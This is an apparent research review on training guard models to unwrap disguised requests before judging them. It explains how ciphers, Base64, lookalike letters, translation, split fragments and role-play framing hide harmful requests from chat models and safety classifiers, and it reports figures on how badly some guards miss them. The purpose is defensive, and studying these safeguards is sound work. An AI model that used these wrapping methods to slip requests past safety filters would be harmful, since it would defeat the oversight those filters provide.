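# Training guard models to unwrap disguised harmful requests before judging them

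## Guard models, rationales and wrapped requests

A guard model labels text passing through an AI system as safe or unsafe. It is separate from the chat model, the large language model that answers the user, and it checks the chat model's input, output, or both. Companies add guards because chat models sometimes comply with harmful requests despite their training. People often disguise such requests by putting them in a cipher, translating them, breaking them into pieces or setting them inside a story. A guard that misses the hidden request tends to let it through. One proposed remedy is to train the guard to write out the hidden request in plain words before it gives a label. It is an open question whether a guard trained this way handles unfamiliar disguises better than one trained only to output labels.

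### Where a guard sits

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences of this kind, sorts them by whether they act before the chat model receives the prompt, while it is computing, or after it has produced an answer. Those that act while the model is computing usually need access to its internal activity. A separate guard model works before or after the chat model runs. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes the usual production setup as a prompt filter before the chat model and a response filter after it, each of which requires an extra run of the guard.

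*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) defines prompt moderation as determining whether the user's request is unsafe, and response moderation as determining whether the answer is unsafe given that request. Disguising a request mainly makes prompt moderation harder, since the answer may well be in plain words. But a response filter has to wait for the answer, and Wang and colleagues consider that delay its main drawback.

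When a guard flags something, the system can replace the answer with a stock refusal or send the request elsewhere. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a system that sends users' flagged Fable 5 requests to Opus 5, which has less biological capability.

Developers also train chat models to refuse requests themselves. *GLiGuard* (2026) distinguishes this training, which changes the chat model's own weights, from a guard, which moderates from outside. An operator can therefore retrain or replace a guard without changing the model that serves users, but must run a second model, usually a small one. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes Llama Guard 3 as Meta's adaptation of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for safety classification, and WildGuard as a model from the Allen Institute for AI built on the seven-billion-parameter Mistral-7B. A guard of this size may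 not be able to read every request that the chat model can answer.

### Training on labels and training on rationales

The guard's verdict is its final label, safe or unsafe. Developers make a guard by fine-tuning an existing language model, which means training it further on pairs of inputs and target outputs. In label-only training, the target output is only the verdict. For example, the training target for *DecipherGuard* (2025), a guard for obfuscated prompts, adds a single token, "unsafe", to the text of the prompt. A token is the unit of text that language models process, either a word or part of one.

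In rationale training the target also contains a rationale, a passage of reasoning that comes before the verdict. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, writes the difference down compactly. Let *x* be the input, *y* the verdict and *r* a rationale of *T* tokens. A label-only guard learns P(*y* | *x*). A rationale guard learns

P(*r*, *y* | *x*) = P(*r*₁ | *x*) · P(*r*₂ | *x*, *r*₁) · … · P(*r*_T | *x*, *r*₁, …, *r*_T−1) · P(*y* | *x*, *r*),

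so it must predict every token of the rationale, and it produces the verdict with the rationale already in view. In Na's set-up the input tokens carry no training signal in either case. Only the target does.

For example, moving every letter one place down the alphabet disguises the harmless request "How do I water a fern?"

| | Label-only training | Rationale training with unwrapping |
|---|---|---|
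| Input | Ipx ep J xbufs b gfso? | Ipx ep J xbufs b gfso? |
| Target | safe | Each letter stands one place too far along. Moved back, the text reads: "How do I water a fern?" The user wants advice on a houseplant. Verdict: safe |

The input is a wrapped request, in which encoding, translation, splitting or role-play framing hides the meaning. To unwrap it, the guard recovers the plain request and states it in the rationale. The label-only target would be the same word for any harmless question in any cipher, so a guard can learn to produce it without working out that the sentence is about a fern. The rationale target is hard to learn without undoing the shift.

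Some rationales discuss which policy category might apply without ever restating what the user asked, so a result about rationales in general may not hold for those that state the request plainly. Writing any rationale also takes time. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 outputs about three tokens on average, with a delay of 29 milliseconds. It also reports that its own guard, which writes no reasoning for routine decisions, is 12.6 to 15.7 times faster than GuardReasoner, which reasons in text before each verdict.

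### Four kinds of wrapping

Ciphers and encodings replace characters according to a rule. The shifted fern sentence uses a Caesar cipher, and Base64 is a standard encoding that writes computer data as ordinary characters. Milder versions swap letters for lookalikes from other alphabets or insert invisible characters. A person may not notice these changes, but they alter the string the model receives. The guard has to work out the rule, unless the prompt names it, and apply it without mistakes. Because the rule is exact, software can check the recovered text letter by letter.

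Translation can also disguise a request. No character rule turns "¿Cómo riego un helecho?" back into English, so the guard model has to know Spanish. For mixed-language text, such as "How do I regar un helecho?", it must also recognize that the two parts form one sentence. Several English translations can be correct, so a check on the unwrapping must compare meanings rather than exact wording. The difficulty also depends on the language. Wang and colleagues note that safety training is often weaker in languages with little training text.

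A split request may contain only ordinary English. The user might supply "How do I wat" and "er a fern?" as two labelled strings and ask for an answer to the whole, or spread a task over several small questions. Each piece can be harmless on its own, so the guard must work out the order of the pieces and how they fit together. If they arrive in separate messages, its input must include the conversation so far as well as the latest prompt.

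Role-play hides the purpose of a request in text that needs no decoding. For example, anyone who reads the response to "Write a scene in which an old gardener teaches her apprentice to water a fern" gets watering instructions. To unwrap the request, the guard must state what the answer would give the user without the fiction. This takes judgement, because the same prompt may come from a novelist who wants a scene or from a person who wants the instructions. *SAID* (2025), a defence that requires no training, addresses this by having the chat model itself summarise the core goals of a prompt, then testing whether the model would refuse any of them.

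Success with one kind of wrapping is therefore weak evidence of success with the others. A guard could become excellent at decoding ciphers without getting any better at recognizing harmful requests hidden in stories.

### Mismatched generalisation and the reading gap

The standard account of why disguises work comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which studied the chat models of that spring, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. It proposes two causes. The first is mismatched generalisation, which arises because a model learns its abilities from a large and varied body of text, while its safety training covers a much narrower range of inputs. The model can therefore understand and follow some instructions that resemble nothing in its safety training, so it does not refuse them. Ciphers, split words and translation work this way. The second cause, which mainly explains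 role-play, is competing objectives, in which the training to follow instructions conflicts with the training to refuse. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training data of these closed models and offered both causes as hypotheses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps mismatched generalisation as one of its four groups.

A guard is also a fine-tuned language model, so it has the same problem. Its base model may understand Spanish or Base64, but nearly all of the guard's safety examples were in plain English. A guard may also be unable to read text that the larger chat model can read. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a request written in it. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) describes the same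 gap in guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that prompt filters much faster than the chat model cannot, in general, catch every adversarial prompt.

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, give a rough measure of the gap on harmless text. They told models the shift of a Caesar cipher and asked for the plain words. In December 2024 GPT-4o, then a leading chat model, decoded all the ordinary English test items at a shift of three, 80% at six and 68% at nine. Llama 3.1 8B, the model under Llama Guard 3, got no item exactly right at any of these shifts, in decoding or encoding. Chat models have improved much since, but many guards are still built on models of this size. The models that failed mostly produced reasoning that looked correct, so a guard that unwraps requests may write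 a fluent rationale around a sentence that the user never sent.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, distinguish guards that miss a harmful request because they never recovered its content from guards that recovered the content and still returned "safe". They argue that more training on verdicts can repair only the second failure. They tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on 19 encodings. Llama Guard 3's base model could not decode 12 of them, and WildGuard's could not decode 14. Neither guard blocked more than 2 in 100 harmful requests in any genuine cipher. Using a simple classifier fitted to each guard's internal activity, the researchers could not establish whether the guards had read any of these enciphered requests. They could establish this for some requests disguised with invisible characters. In roughly 8 of 100 such harmful prompts for Llama Guard 3 and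 7 of 100 for WildGuard, the harmful content was recoverable from the guard's internal activity, but the guard still passed the prompt.

Unwrapping might help with both failures. If the guard already represents the request's content internally, writing that content out places it in the guard's context before the verdict. If the guard can't decode the input, it has to be trained to do so, and training on one cipher may not help it decode another.

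### Measuring a guard

A test needs harmless requests in the same wrapping as the harmful ones, so that a model can't infer the label from the wrapping. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested chat models on requests written in lookalike letters. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of the harmful requests and 99% of the harmless ones, compared with 92% and 10% in plain text. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the harmful requests in lookalike letters but only 30% of the harmless ones. A test with only harmful requests would have ranked Qwen below Llama.

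Suppose a guard receives 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless wrapped requests, scores each one, and flags those that score above a threshold. The table shows invented results for the same guard at two thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 80 | 55 |
| Harmful, passed | 20 | 45 |
| Harmless, flagged | 50 | 10 |
| Harmless, passed | 950 | 990 |
| Precision | 80/130 = 0.62 | 55/65 = 0.85 |
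| Recall | 80/100 = 0.80 | 55/100 = 0.55 |
| F1 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| False-positive rate | 50/1,000 = 5% | 10/1,000 = 1% |

Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful requests that the guard flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and benchmarks such as TRACE, by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), report it as a single score for a guard. The two columns have almost the same F1, even though the guard misses more than twice as many harmful requests in the second. F1 also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless requests in the test. With 100 harmless requests instead of 1,000 and the same 5% error rate, the first column's F1 would rise to 0.86 with no change in the guard.

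Recall at a fixed false-positive rate avoids this. The tester sets a limit on the share of harmless requests that the guard may wrongly flag, adjusts the threshold to meet that limit, and reports recall at that threshold. For the guard in the table, recall at a 1% false-positive rate is 0.55. The right limit depends on how the guard will be used. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes classifiers that the company deliberately set to trigger on some requests it knows are likely benign, as a safety margin.

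Studies define attack success rate differently. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it gets past the guard and the chat model then gives a harmful answer. They separately report the share that gets past the guard. At the lower threshold, 20 of the 100 harmful requests pass the guard. If the chat model answers 12 of those harmfully and refuses or misunderstands the rest, the attack success rate is 12% by their definition and 20% in a study that tests only the guard. A chat model that cannot read a cipher will lower the first figure even if the guard catches no more requests.

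### The comparison that would settle the question

High recall on familiar disguises is weak evidence that a guard model will catch new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guards, and the most accurate overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0% accuracy on prompts from public benchmarks to 33.8% on new ones. The test therefore has to use held-out wrapping methods, which are ways of hiding a request that were absent from training. It also matters how much these methods differ from the training ones. For a guard trained on a Caesar shift of three, a shift of nine is a much smaller change than a role-play story.

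An experiment can test whether learning to unwrap requests carries over to new disguises better than learning labels alone. Researchers can fine-tune two copies of the same base model on the same set of wrapped harmful requests and their benign counterparts. One copy trains on the verdicts alone, and the other on the same verdicts preceded by unwrapping rationales. The researchers then test both copies on requests in held-out wrappings and compare their recall at the same false-positive rate. If the second copy catches more harmful requests, and the copies differ only in the rationales, then learning to unwrap has carried over better.

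## How unwrapping rationales are written and trained

Public safety datasets mostly pair prompts with labels and contain no reasoning, so developers who want to train a guard on rationales have to produce them, usually by asking a stronger model to write them. To train a guard to unwrap requests, they also need wrapped prompts whose plain text they already know. They can then have the stronger model write a rationale for each wrapped prompt, discard the faulty ones and fine-tune the guard on the rest. A further round of training can focus on prompts the guard still gets wrong. GuardReasoner, the standard example of a guard trained on rationales, was trained with most of these steps, but its developers never asked for the prompts to be decoded.

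### Wrapping labelled requests

The training data starts as plain requests already labeled safe or unsafe. Wrapping a request changes its form without changing what the user wants, so the wrapped copy keeps the label. A short program can apply a cipher or split a sentence in two, and the original is then exactly the text the guard model should recover.

Disguising a request through translation or role-play usually requires a language model, which may change the meaning. A model asked to turn "How do I prune a rose?" into a garden scene could write about an apprentice's nerves and leave out the pruning. The stored plain text would then not match the prompt. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which produced 262,000 prompts and answers for training chat models, used two classifiers to discard rewritten prompts that had drifted off topic or no longer carried the original's risk.

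All versions of a request should go in the same set, either training or test. If a guard is trained on the rose question in German and then tested on it in cipher, it may recognise the sentence from a few clues and only appear to have decoded it.

### Benign counterparts

If every enciphered prompt in the training set is harmful, a guard can classify all of them correctly just by detecting the cipher. A guard that does this will also flag a harmless enciphered question about roses. Adding rationales does not remove the problem, because the guard may learn to decode the text for the rationale and still base its verdict on the presence of a cipher.

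Training on benign counterparts, harmless requests in the same wrapping as the harmful ones, teaches a model not to treat the wrapping itself as a sign of harm. *WildTeaming at Scale* tested this on a chat model, fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on general instructions mixed with equal numbers of plain harmful, plain harmless, wrapped harmful and wrapped harmless prompts. The model refused 1.6% of 250 harmless wrapped test prompts. A version whose safety examples were all harmful refused 54.4% of them, while the share of harmful wrapped prompts that drew a harmful answer fell only from 1.7% to 0.2%.

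Refusals of undisguised harmless questions that sound dangerous rose only slightly, from 8.8% to 10.0%. This means the model had learned to treat the disguise itself as a sign of harm, rather than becoming more cautious overall. A guard model learns its verdicts from the same kind of data, so it is likely to learn the same shortcut.

In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) avoided this by rewriting harmful and harmless prompts with the same tool. Their training set, WildGuardTrain, has 86,759 items, of which 20,267 contain a reworded harmful prompt and 20,089 a reworded harmless one. They also added plain harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones or deal with sensitive subjects.

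Harmful and harmless prompts have to be balanced within each wrapping method. If the harmful prompts are all in Base64 and the harmless ones all in Spanish, a guard could infer the label from the wrapping, even though the set is balanced overall. Wrapped harmless prompts are also useful for testing. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests for language models, measures over-caution with 971 harmless prompts from WildGuard's test set, some of them inside stories or role-play.

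### What the rationale should contain

In a useful rationale, the guard names the wrapping, recovers the text, restates the request in plain words and applies the safety policy to that request. The table shows the same harmless question in four wrappings, each with a possible training target for the guard.

| Wrapping | Prompt | Rationale and verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shift cipher | Krz gr L suxqh d urvh? | This is a Caesar cipher with a shift of three. Moving each letter back three places gives "How do I prune a rose?" The user wants gardening advice, which the policy allows. Verdict: safe |
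| Translation | Wie schneide ich eine Rose? | The prompt is in German. In English it reads "How do I prune a rose?" The user wants gardening advice, which the policy allows. Verdict: safe |
| Two fragments | A = "How do I pru" and B = "ne a rose?" Answer A followed by B. | The prompt defines two strings and asks for an answer to the whole. Joined in order, they read "How do I prune a rose?" The user wants gardening advice, which the policy allows. Verdict: safe |
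| Role-play | Write a scene in which a head gardener teaches an apprentice to prune a rose. | The prompt asks for fiction, but a full answer would contain working instructions for pruning. Without the story, the request is "How do I prune a rose?" The user wants gardening advice, which the policy allows. Verdict: safe |

For a harmful request in the same cipher, the target would begin with the same sentence about a shift of three. The two targets first differ at the recovered text. This should teach the guard to decode the cipher before judging the request.

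A program can compare the cipher and fragment rows with the stored text. For the German row, it should also accept "How do I cut a rose?", because *schneiden* means both "cut" and "prune". A person or another model has to judge the role-play row.

The cipher rationale may also be too brief for a small guard. It goes from the wrapped sentence to the plain one in one step, and Llama 3.1 8B decoded none of Musawi and Lu's Caesar test items correctly. A longer rationale could decode one letter at a time (K to H, r to o, z to w) so that the guard can learn each step, but this would make the verdict slower.

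For ordinary prompts, short rationales seem to be enough. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on rationales of different lengths. One-sentence rationales of about 15 tokens gave the same average F1 on standard safety benchmarks (0.841) as full rationales of about 300 tokens. Compared with a label-only guard, the full rationales increased the time per prompt by 171% and the one-sentence rationales by 35%. Fifteen tokens would be enough to restate a translated request, but not to decode one letter by letter.

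### Faults in rationales

Some rationales contain an invented decoding. A model that can decode only part of the cipher in the table might write "How do I plant a rose?" The sentence is fluent, its words have the right lengths, and the verdict of "safe" is still correct. A filter that checks only verdicts would keep this rationale, and the guard would learn to make plausible guesses instead of decoding. Comparing the decoding with the stored plain text makes the error easy to catch.

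The writer may also obey the recovered text instead of judging it. After decoding the question about roses, it might continue with "Cut just above a bud that faces outward" and never get to the policy, because chat models have had far more practice answering questions than classifying them. A guard that picked up this habit would answer harmful requests inside its own rationale. A fixed format helps by putting the recovered text in quotation marks and requiring the next sentence to describe what the user wants.

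Showing the correct label to the model that writes the rationales causes a less obvious fault. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o the prompt, the chat model's response and the correct labels, and asked it for the reasoning in between. Sreedhar and colleagues did the same with DeepSeek-R1. This makes the verdict agree with the label, but the writing model no longer has to understand the prompt. If it is told that an enciphered prompt is harmful, it can write that the user has hidden something and probably means harm. That rationale decodes nothing and teaches the guard to flag ciphers.

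The rationale writer will also produce arguments for wrong labels. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to label much of their data, then had people check a sample of 500 items. The labels for prompt harm agreed with the human majority on 92% of them. If the other 8% are mostly GPT-4's mistakes, a rationale writer given those labels will argue confidently for each mistake.

Sreedhar and colleagues read 100 of their rationales and often found repetition, excessive length and explicit references to the correct label, which they had told DeepSeek-R1 not to mention. They then used text-matching rules and a judge model to find faulty rationales, and had those rewritten. A rationale that works backwards from the label without mentioning it can still pass these filters, and the researchers list as a limitation that they did not thoroughly check whether the reasoning was correct.

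Developers can instead withhold the label, let the writer reach its own verdict and discard the rationales with wrong verdicts. But they lose the prompts that the writer misjudges, which are probably among the most useful. They can also supply the true plain text and withhold only the label. The recovered text is then correct and the verdict is the writer's own, but the writer may still make up the decoding steps. For ciphers, a program can write those steps instead.

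### The supervised loss

Fine-tuning adjusts the guard to make the target text more probable. For an input *x* with verdict *y*, the label-only loss is

L_label = −log P(*y* | *x*).

With a rationale *r*, the loss is

L_rationale = −log P(*r* | *x*) − log P(*y* | *x*, *r*),

where the first term is the sum of the losses on the rationale's tokens.

Training minimises the average of either loss over the training set. GuardReasoner's loss has the second form, where *x* includes the instruction and the chat model's response.

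If the guard gives the correct one-token verdict a probability of 0.9, the label-only loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. Adding a 60-token rationale to the target, with each token also at 0.9, raises the total loss to about 6.4. The verdict contributes 1/61 of that total, so most of the training goes into the wording of the rationale. The loss also gives no special weight to the recovered text, so writing "plant" in place of "prune" may add no more to the loss than an unexpected word in a stock phrase, although it changes the request.

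Supervised training also differs from use because the guard learns to predict the verdict from a correct rationale, but in use it has only the rationale it has just written. *RSafe* (2025) describes a reasoning guard as two functions, one that produces a rationale and one that maps the rationale to a verdict. Supervised training always gives the second function a correct rationale, so the guard never learns to handle requests it has decoded wrongly. Training on the guard's own outputs can address this.

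Developers can also train one guard to answer with or without a rationale. Sreedhar and colleagues put a marker in front of each prompt and trained on half of the examples with rationales and half with labels only, so the operator can choose the mode for each prompt. Such a guard might write rationales only for prompts that look wrapped, though they did not test that use.

*RealGuard* trains a guard to make three safety decisions, first with written rationales and then without them. Each of three training stages replaces the rationale for one more decision with the model's internal states, which the model takes back in as input. This saves time, but the guard no longer writes out the recovered sentence, which a program could compare with the original. A separate decoder supplies explanations on request.

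### GuardReasoner's training data and preference training

Liu and colleagues built their corpus of 127,544 examples from four public datasets: WildGuardTrain (86,759), BeaverTails (27,186), Aegis (10,798) and ToxicChat (2,801). Each example covers up to three tasks: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the chat model refused, and whether its response is harmful. GPT-4o wrote 460,659 reasoning steps for the corpus, an average of 3.6 per example. The researchers instructed it to write between one and ten steps, each as small as possible, and to reach a conclusion that matched the given labels.

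Three of the four datasets kept the same number of examples after rationales were added. Only ToxicChat shrank, from 5,082 examples. Liu and colleagues therefore seem to have discarded few rationales, if any, from the other three, and to have relied on their instructions to GPT-4o for quality.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on this corpus for three epochs, or passes through the data. To find hard samples, they then generated several outputs from the fine-tuned guard for each training prompt, with enough randomness for the outputs to differ. A prompt counted as hard if some verdicts were right and others wrong. They collected more hard samples using three further guards, each trained on a different part of the corpus. This produced about 23,000 pairs of outputs for the 1B model, 14,000 for the 3B and 15,000 for the 8B.

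Each pair consists of an output with the right verdict and one with a wrong verdict, both including their rationales. Liu and colleagues trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. The loss for a pair is

L = −α log σ(A − B),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A and B compare the guard in training with a frozen copy from before this stage:

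A = β log [P(correct output) / P_frozen(correct output)]

B = β log [P(wrong output) / P_frozen(wrong output)]

At the start the two copies are identical, so A and B are both zero and the loss is α × 0.69. The loss falls as the correct output gains probability relative to the wrong one. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.01. If the log-probability of the correct output rises by 10 and that of the wrong output falls by 10, then A − B is 0.2 and the loss falls only to α × 0.60. With β this small, the guard can move a long way from the frozen copy before the loss levels off. Liu and colleagues added the supervised loss to this stage, with a weight of two, to keep the model from collapsing.

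The factor α gives harder prompts more weight:

α = 1 + Norm(number of wrong outputs − number of correct outputs),

where Norm rescales the difference to lie between −0.2 and 0.2. All weights therefore fall between 0.8 and 1.2, and the hardest prompt counts at most one and a half times as much as the easiest.

Choosing the pairs by verdict alone would be a mistake for unwrapping. Suppose a guard cannot read a cipher and guesses each verdict at random. The chance that eight attempts are all right or all wrong is 2 × (1/2)⁸, less than 1%. Nearly every unreadable prompt would therefore get mixed verdicts and count as hard, and training would reward whichever invented decoding preceded a correct guess. Developers can avoid this by also requiring the preferred output to contain the right plain text. An unreadable prompt then has no correct outputs and drops out of the set. The guard needs more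 supervised examples of that cipher before preference training can help.

### GuardReasoner's results

The 8B GuardReasoner averaged an F1 of 84.1 out of 100 over the three tasks. GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step, averaged 78.6, and Llama Guard 3 averaged 63.3. WildGuard, which Rao and colleagues trained without rationales, averaged 82.0.

Liu and colleagues argue that their guard, GuardReasoner, gains most on benchmarks with adversarial prompts, citing ToxicChat, where it scored 78.8 and WildGuard scored 70.8. Results on other benchmarks don't fit this claim. WildGuard's own test set contains prompts reworded in the same way as WildGuard's training data, and GuardReasoner scored 89.2 on it to WildGuard's 88.9. On the harmful prompts of HarmBench, WildGuard led by 98.9 to 91.9.

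These guards have different base models, but the ablations keep the base model fixed and add or remove one part of the recipe at a time. The table shows average F1 over the three tasks.

| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, WildGuardTrain | 74.3 | 73.6 | 78.9 |
| Labels only, all four datasets | 74.7 | 72.7 | 67.5 |
| Rationales | 81.0 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| Rationales, then preferences on the guard's own hard samples | 81.5 | 82.2 | 83.6 |
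| Rationales, then preferences on hard samples from several guards | 82.0 | 82.6 | 84.0 |

Rationales account for most of the improvement, and preference training adds 0.7 to 1.0 points. But on prompt harm alone, preference training lowered the 1B model's score from 78.6 to 77.2.

Among 8B models trained on all four datasets, the one trained with rationales scored 16 points higher than the one trained on labels alone. This gap overstates the benefit for judging disguised harmful requests, because about two thirds of it comes from refusal detection, where the label-only model scored just 56.6. The 8B model trained only on WildGuardTrain's labels is a stronger baseline. It scored 74.3 on prompt harm, compared with 80.4 for the rationale-trained model, though the two also trained on different sets of prompts.

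Liu and colleagues also tested whether the rationales help people find labelling errors. For each of the 8B guard's apparent mistakes, they showed three annotators the original label, the guard's verdict and its explanation. After the annotators corrected labels, the guard's average F1 rose from 84.1 to 91.0. But the annotators reviewed only these apparent mistakes, so corrections could only raise the score. They had also just read an argument for the guard's answer. The researchers call this kind of agreement a crude proxy for explainability, and they did not check whether the rationales supported the verdicts.

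Training the 8B guard took 30.5 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, compared with 21.3 for training on labels on all four datasets. In use, its average output grew from 17 to 260 tokens, and the time per prompt rose from 14 to 36 milliseconds.

### How much of the corpus is wrapped

The reworded prompts in WildGuardTrain make up 47% of that dataset and 32% of GuardReasoner's corpus. The datasets also include conversations with real users, which probably add a few more wrapped prompts. GuardReasoner has therefore trained on at least 40,000 disguised examples.

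These disguises mostly change how a request is framed. *WildTeaming at Scale*, whose tool did the rewording, began with 35 types identified by hand, including role-play, invented settings and coded words, but no letter ciphers or Base64. It then used GPT-4 to collect thousands more from real conversations. Some of those may involve encoding, but ciphers probably make up only a small part of the corpus.

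The rationales have no explicit decoding step either. GPT-4o was instructed to decide whether the request was harmful, whether the chat model had refused and whether the response was harmful, but not to name a disguise, recover hidden text or restate the request. Some rationales will restate the request anyway, since it is natural to begin with what the user wants. Liu and colleagues also show a case in which the guard handled a request nested inside a scenario. GuardReasoner's scores are therefore some evidence about role-play but very little about ciphers, and they do not show whether requiring a restatement would have helped.

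### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

Reinforcement learning does not need written rationales as targets. The guard writes its own rationale and verdict, and training makes rewarded outputs more probable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines a verifiable reward as one that comes from a simple deterministic function rather than from another model. For a guard, the function can return 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several outputs for one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

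Sreedhar and colleagues tried GRPO on Llama 3.1 8B and could not improve on supervised training. Their best run focused on difficult prompts and started from a guard they had already fine-tuned on 5,000 rationales. It gained 1% on one response benchmark, lost 1% to 2% on all the others, and lowered the average F1 by 1.1%. Guards trained this way also tended to miss more harmful content, so the researchers tried different penalties for misses and false alarms. A second round of supervised training on difficult prompts improved on the original guard by about 0.5%.

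None of these runs rewarded the guard for recovering hidden text. Rewarding only the verdict has the weakness described earlier for preference pairs, because a guard that guesses will be right on many prompts and training will reinforce whatever it wrote before the verdict. For ciphers and fragments, the reward function could also require the decoded text to match the stored plain text exactly. The guard would then get no reward for a wrong decoding such as "How do I plant a rose?", but it could improve only on ciphers it already decodes some of the time.

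## Theoretical reasons why writing out the hidden request might help

Unwrapping might help for two reasons. First, recovering a disguised request may take more computation than a guard can do before it outputs a single word, and writing a rationale lets it do the extra steps. Second, writing down the plain request may turn an unfamiliar input into a familiar one that the guard's ordinary safety training covers. Each reason fits some kinds of wrapping much better than others.

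### Written steps as extra computation

A language model produces each token by passing the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. A guard model that outputs only a label has to identify the cipher, decode the request and judge it in a single pass. A guard that writes a rationale first gets another pass for each token it writes, and each pass can use the tokens already written.

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured where written reasoning improves a model's answers. It compiled 1,218 comparisons of written reasoning with direct answering, drawn from 110 papers. Reasoning added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without. In the paper's own experiments, reasoning mainly helped models carry out a plan step by step, but ordinary software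 carried out the same plans better. These results come from prompting models, without fine-tuning on rationales. They suggest that a guard should gain more from unwrapping a cipher, which is a symbolic task, than from unwrapping a story.

To decode the shift cipher "Jqy fq K dqkn cp gii?", a guard moves each letter back two places regardless of its neighbours, so a network could in principle decode all fifteen letters in parallel in one pass. But each stage of the task depends on the one before. The guard needs the shift before it can recover the letters, the letters before it can read "How do I boil an egg?", and the sentence before it can judge the request. Wrapping the request twice adds another stage.

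Even so, models have decoded badly without writing. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) gave the 2023 version of GPT-4 seven-letter strings encoded with each of the 25 possible alphabet shifts, and told it the shift. For most shifts, it got none right when it answered directly. When it wrote out one letter at a time, its accuracy averaged 32%. When it was told to follow the same steps but print an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, accuracy fell back to about the level of direct answers. The extra steps therefore didn't help unless the model wrote out the decoded letters. Musawi and Lu give a similar example from GPT-4o, which decoded a text correctly after listing every letter mapping but got an encoding task wrong when it answered at once.

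Prabhakar and colleagues also cite research in which models explicitly trained to compute without writing out their steps learned to do so. A label-only guard trained on enough enciphered prompts might likewise learn to decode them internally. For simple ciphers, the premise therefore describes what guards are likely to learn from labels, though they may be able to learn more.

### Whether a decoded request is a familiar one

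After the guard decodes a disguised request, its rationale contains the kind of sentence that is common in safety datasets. If the guard judged that sentence alone, its verdict should be as accurate as for a plain prompt. But the wrapped prompt is still in the guard's context, and the verdict may not follow from the decoded text.

Models sometimes give final answers that contradict their own correct steps. In one of Prabhakar and colleagues' tests, which used nonsense strings with each letter shifted by four, GPT-4 decoded every letter correctly in 21 of 100 cases but gave a wrong final answer in 14 of those 21. A guard could likewise recover the hidden sentence correctly and then give a verdict that doesn't follow from it. Na found signs that a reasoning guard's verdict was usually set before it wrote the rationale, but this was on ordinary benchmarks, where there is little to decode.

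Researchers can test this premise by comparing a guard's recall on wrapped requests it decoded correctly with its recall on the same requests in plain words. Lower recall on the wrapped versions would mean that decoding had not made the input fully familiar.

### Information and computation

One objection to rationales is that the guard writes them itself, using only the input. Let *X* be the input, *R* the rationale and *Y* the correct label. The guard computes *R* from *X*, perhaps with some random sampling, and has no other access to *Y*. For anyone who already has *X*, then, *R* adds nothing about *Y*:

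P(*Y* | *X*, *R*) = P(*Y* | *X*), or equivalently I(*Y*; *R* | *X*) = 0.

The second expression is the conditional mutual information, the number of bits that *R* adds about *Y* once *X* is known. Na presents this argument and calls it real but weak because it accounts for information but not computation.

An observer with unlimited computing power could label "Jqy fq K dqkn cp gii?" as accurately as the plain sentence, since the one determines the other. A guard with a fixed number of layers may not be able to. Let *V* be the set of labelling rules that the guard can carry out in a single pass. Then

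lowest error in *V* using *X* and *R* ≤ lowest error in *V* using *X* alone,

because a rule is free to ignore *R*. The left side can be strictly smaller even though *R* adds no information. If every rule that decodes the cipher and judges the sentence in one pass lies outside *V*, but the rule that judges a plain sentence lies inside it, a rationale containing the plain sentence lowers the error.

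The equation also applies only when the guard is in use. During training, the rationale comes from outside the guard and can add information. For the egg question, a label-only target is one word, which carries at most one bit if safe and unsafe prompts are equally common. The rationale target pairs fifteen enciphered letters with fifteen plain ones, and each pair is evidence about the cipher's rule. This information may matter as much as the extra passes, since a guard can't use extra computation to apply a rule it has never learned.

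Na expects reasoning to help when a decision has several real steps, as with compositional rules, but not in short, single-step labelling. Judging an enciphered request takes several such steps, whereas judging a plain one usually takes only one.

### Recall and false alarms

A simple formula shows how much depends on decoding. Suppose a guard correctly decodes a share *d* of the harmful requests in some wrapping. Among those it flags a share *j*, which, if the second premise holds, equals its recall on the same requests in plain words. When decoding fails, it flags a share *b*. Every harmful request is either decoded or not, so

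recall = P(decoded) × P(flagged | decoded) + P(not decoded) × P(flagged | not decoded)

= *d*·*j* + (1 − *d*)·*b*.

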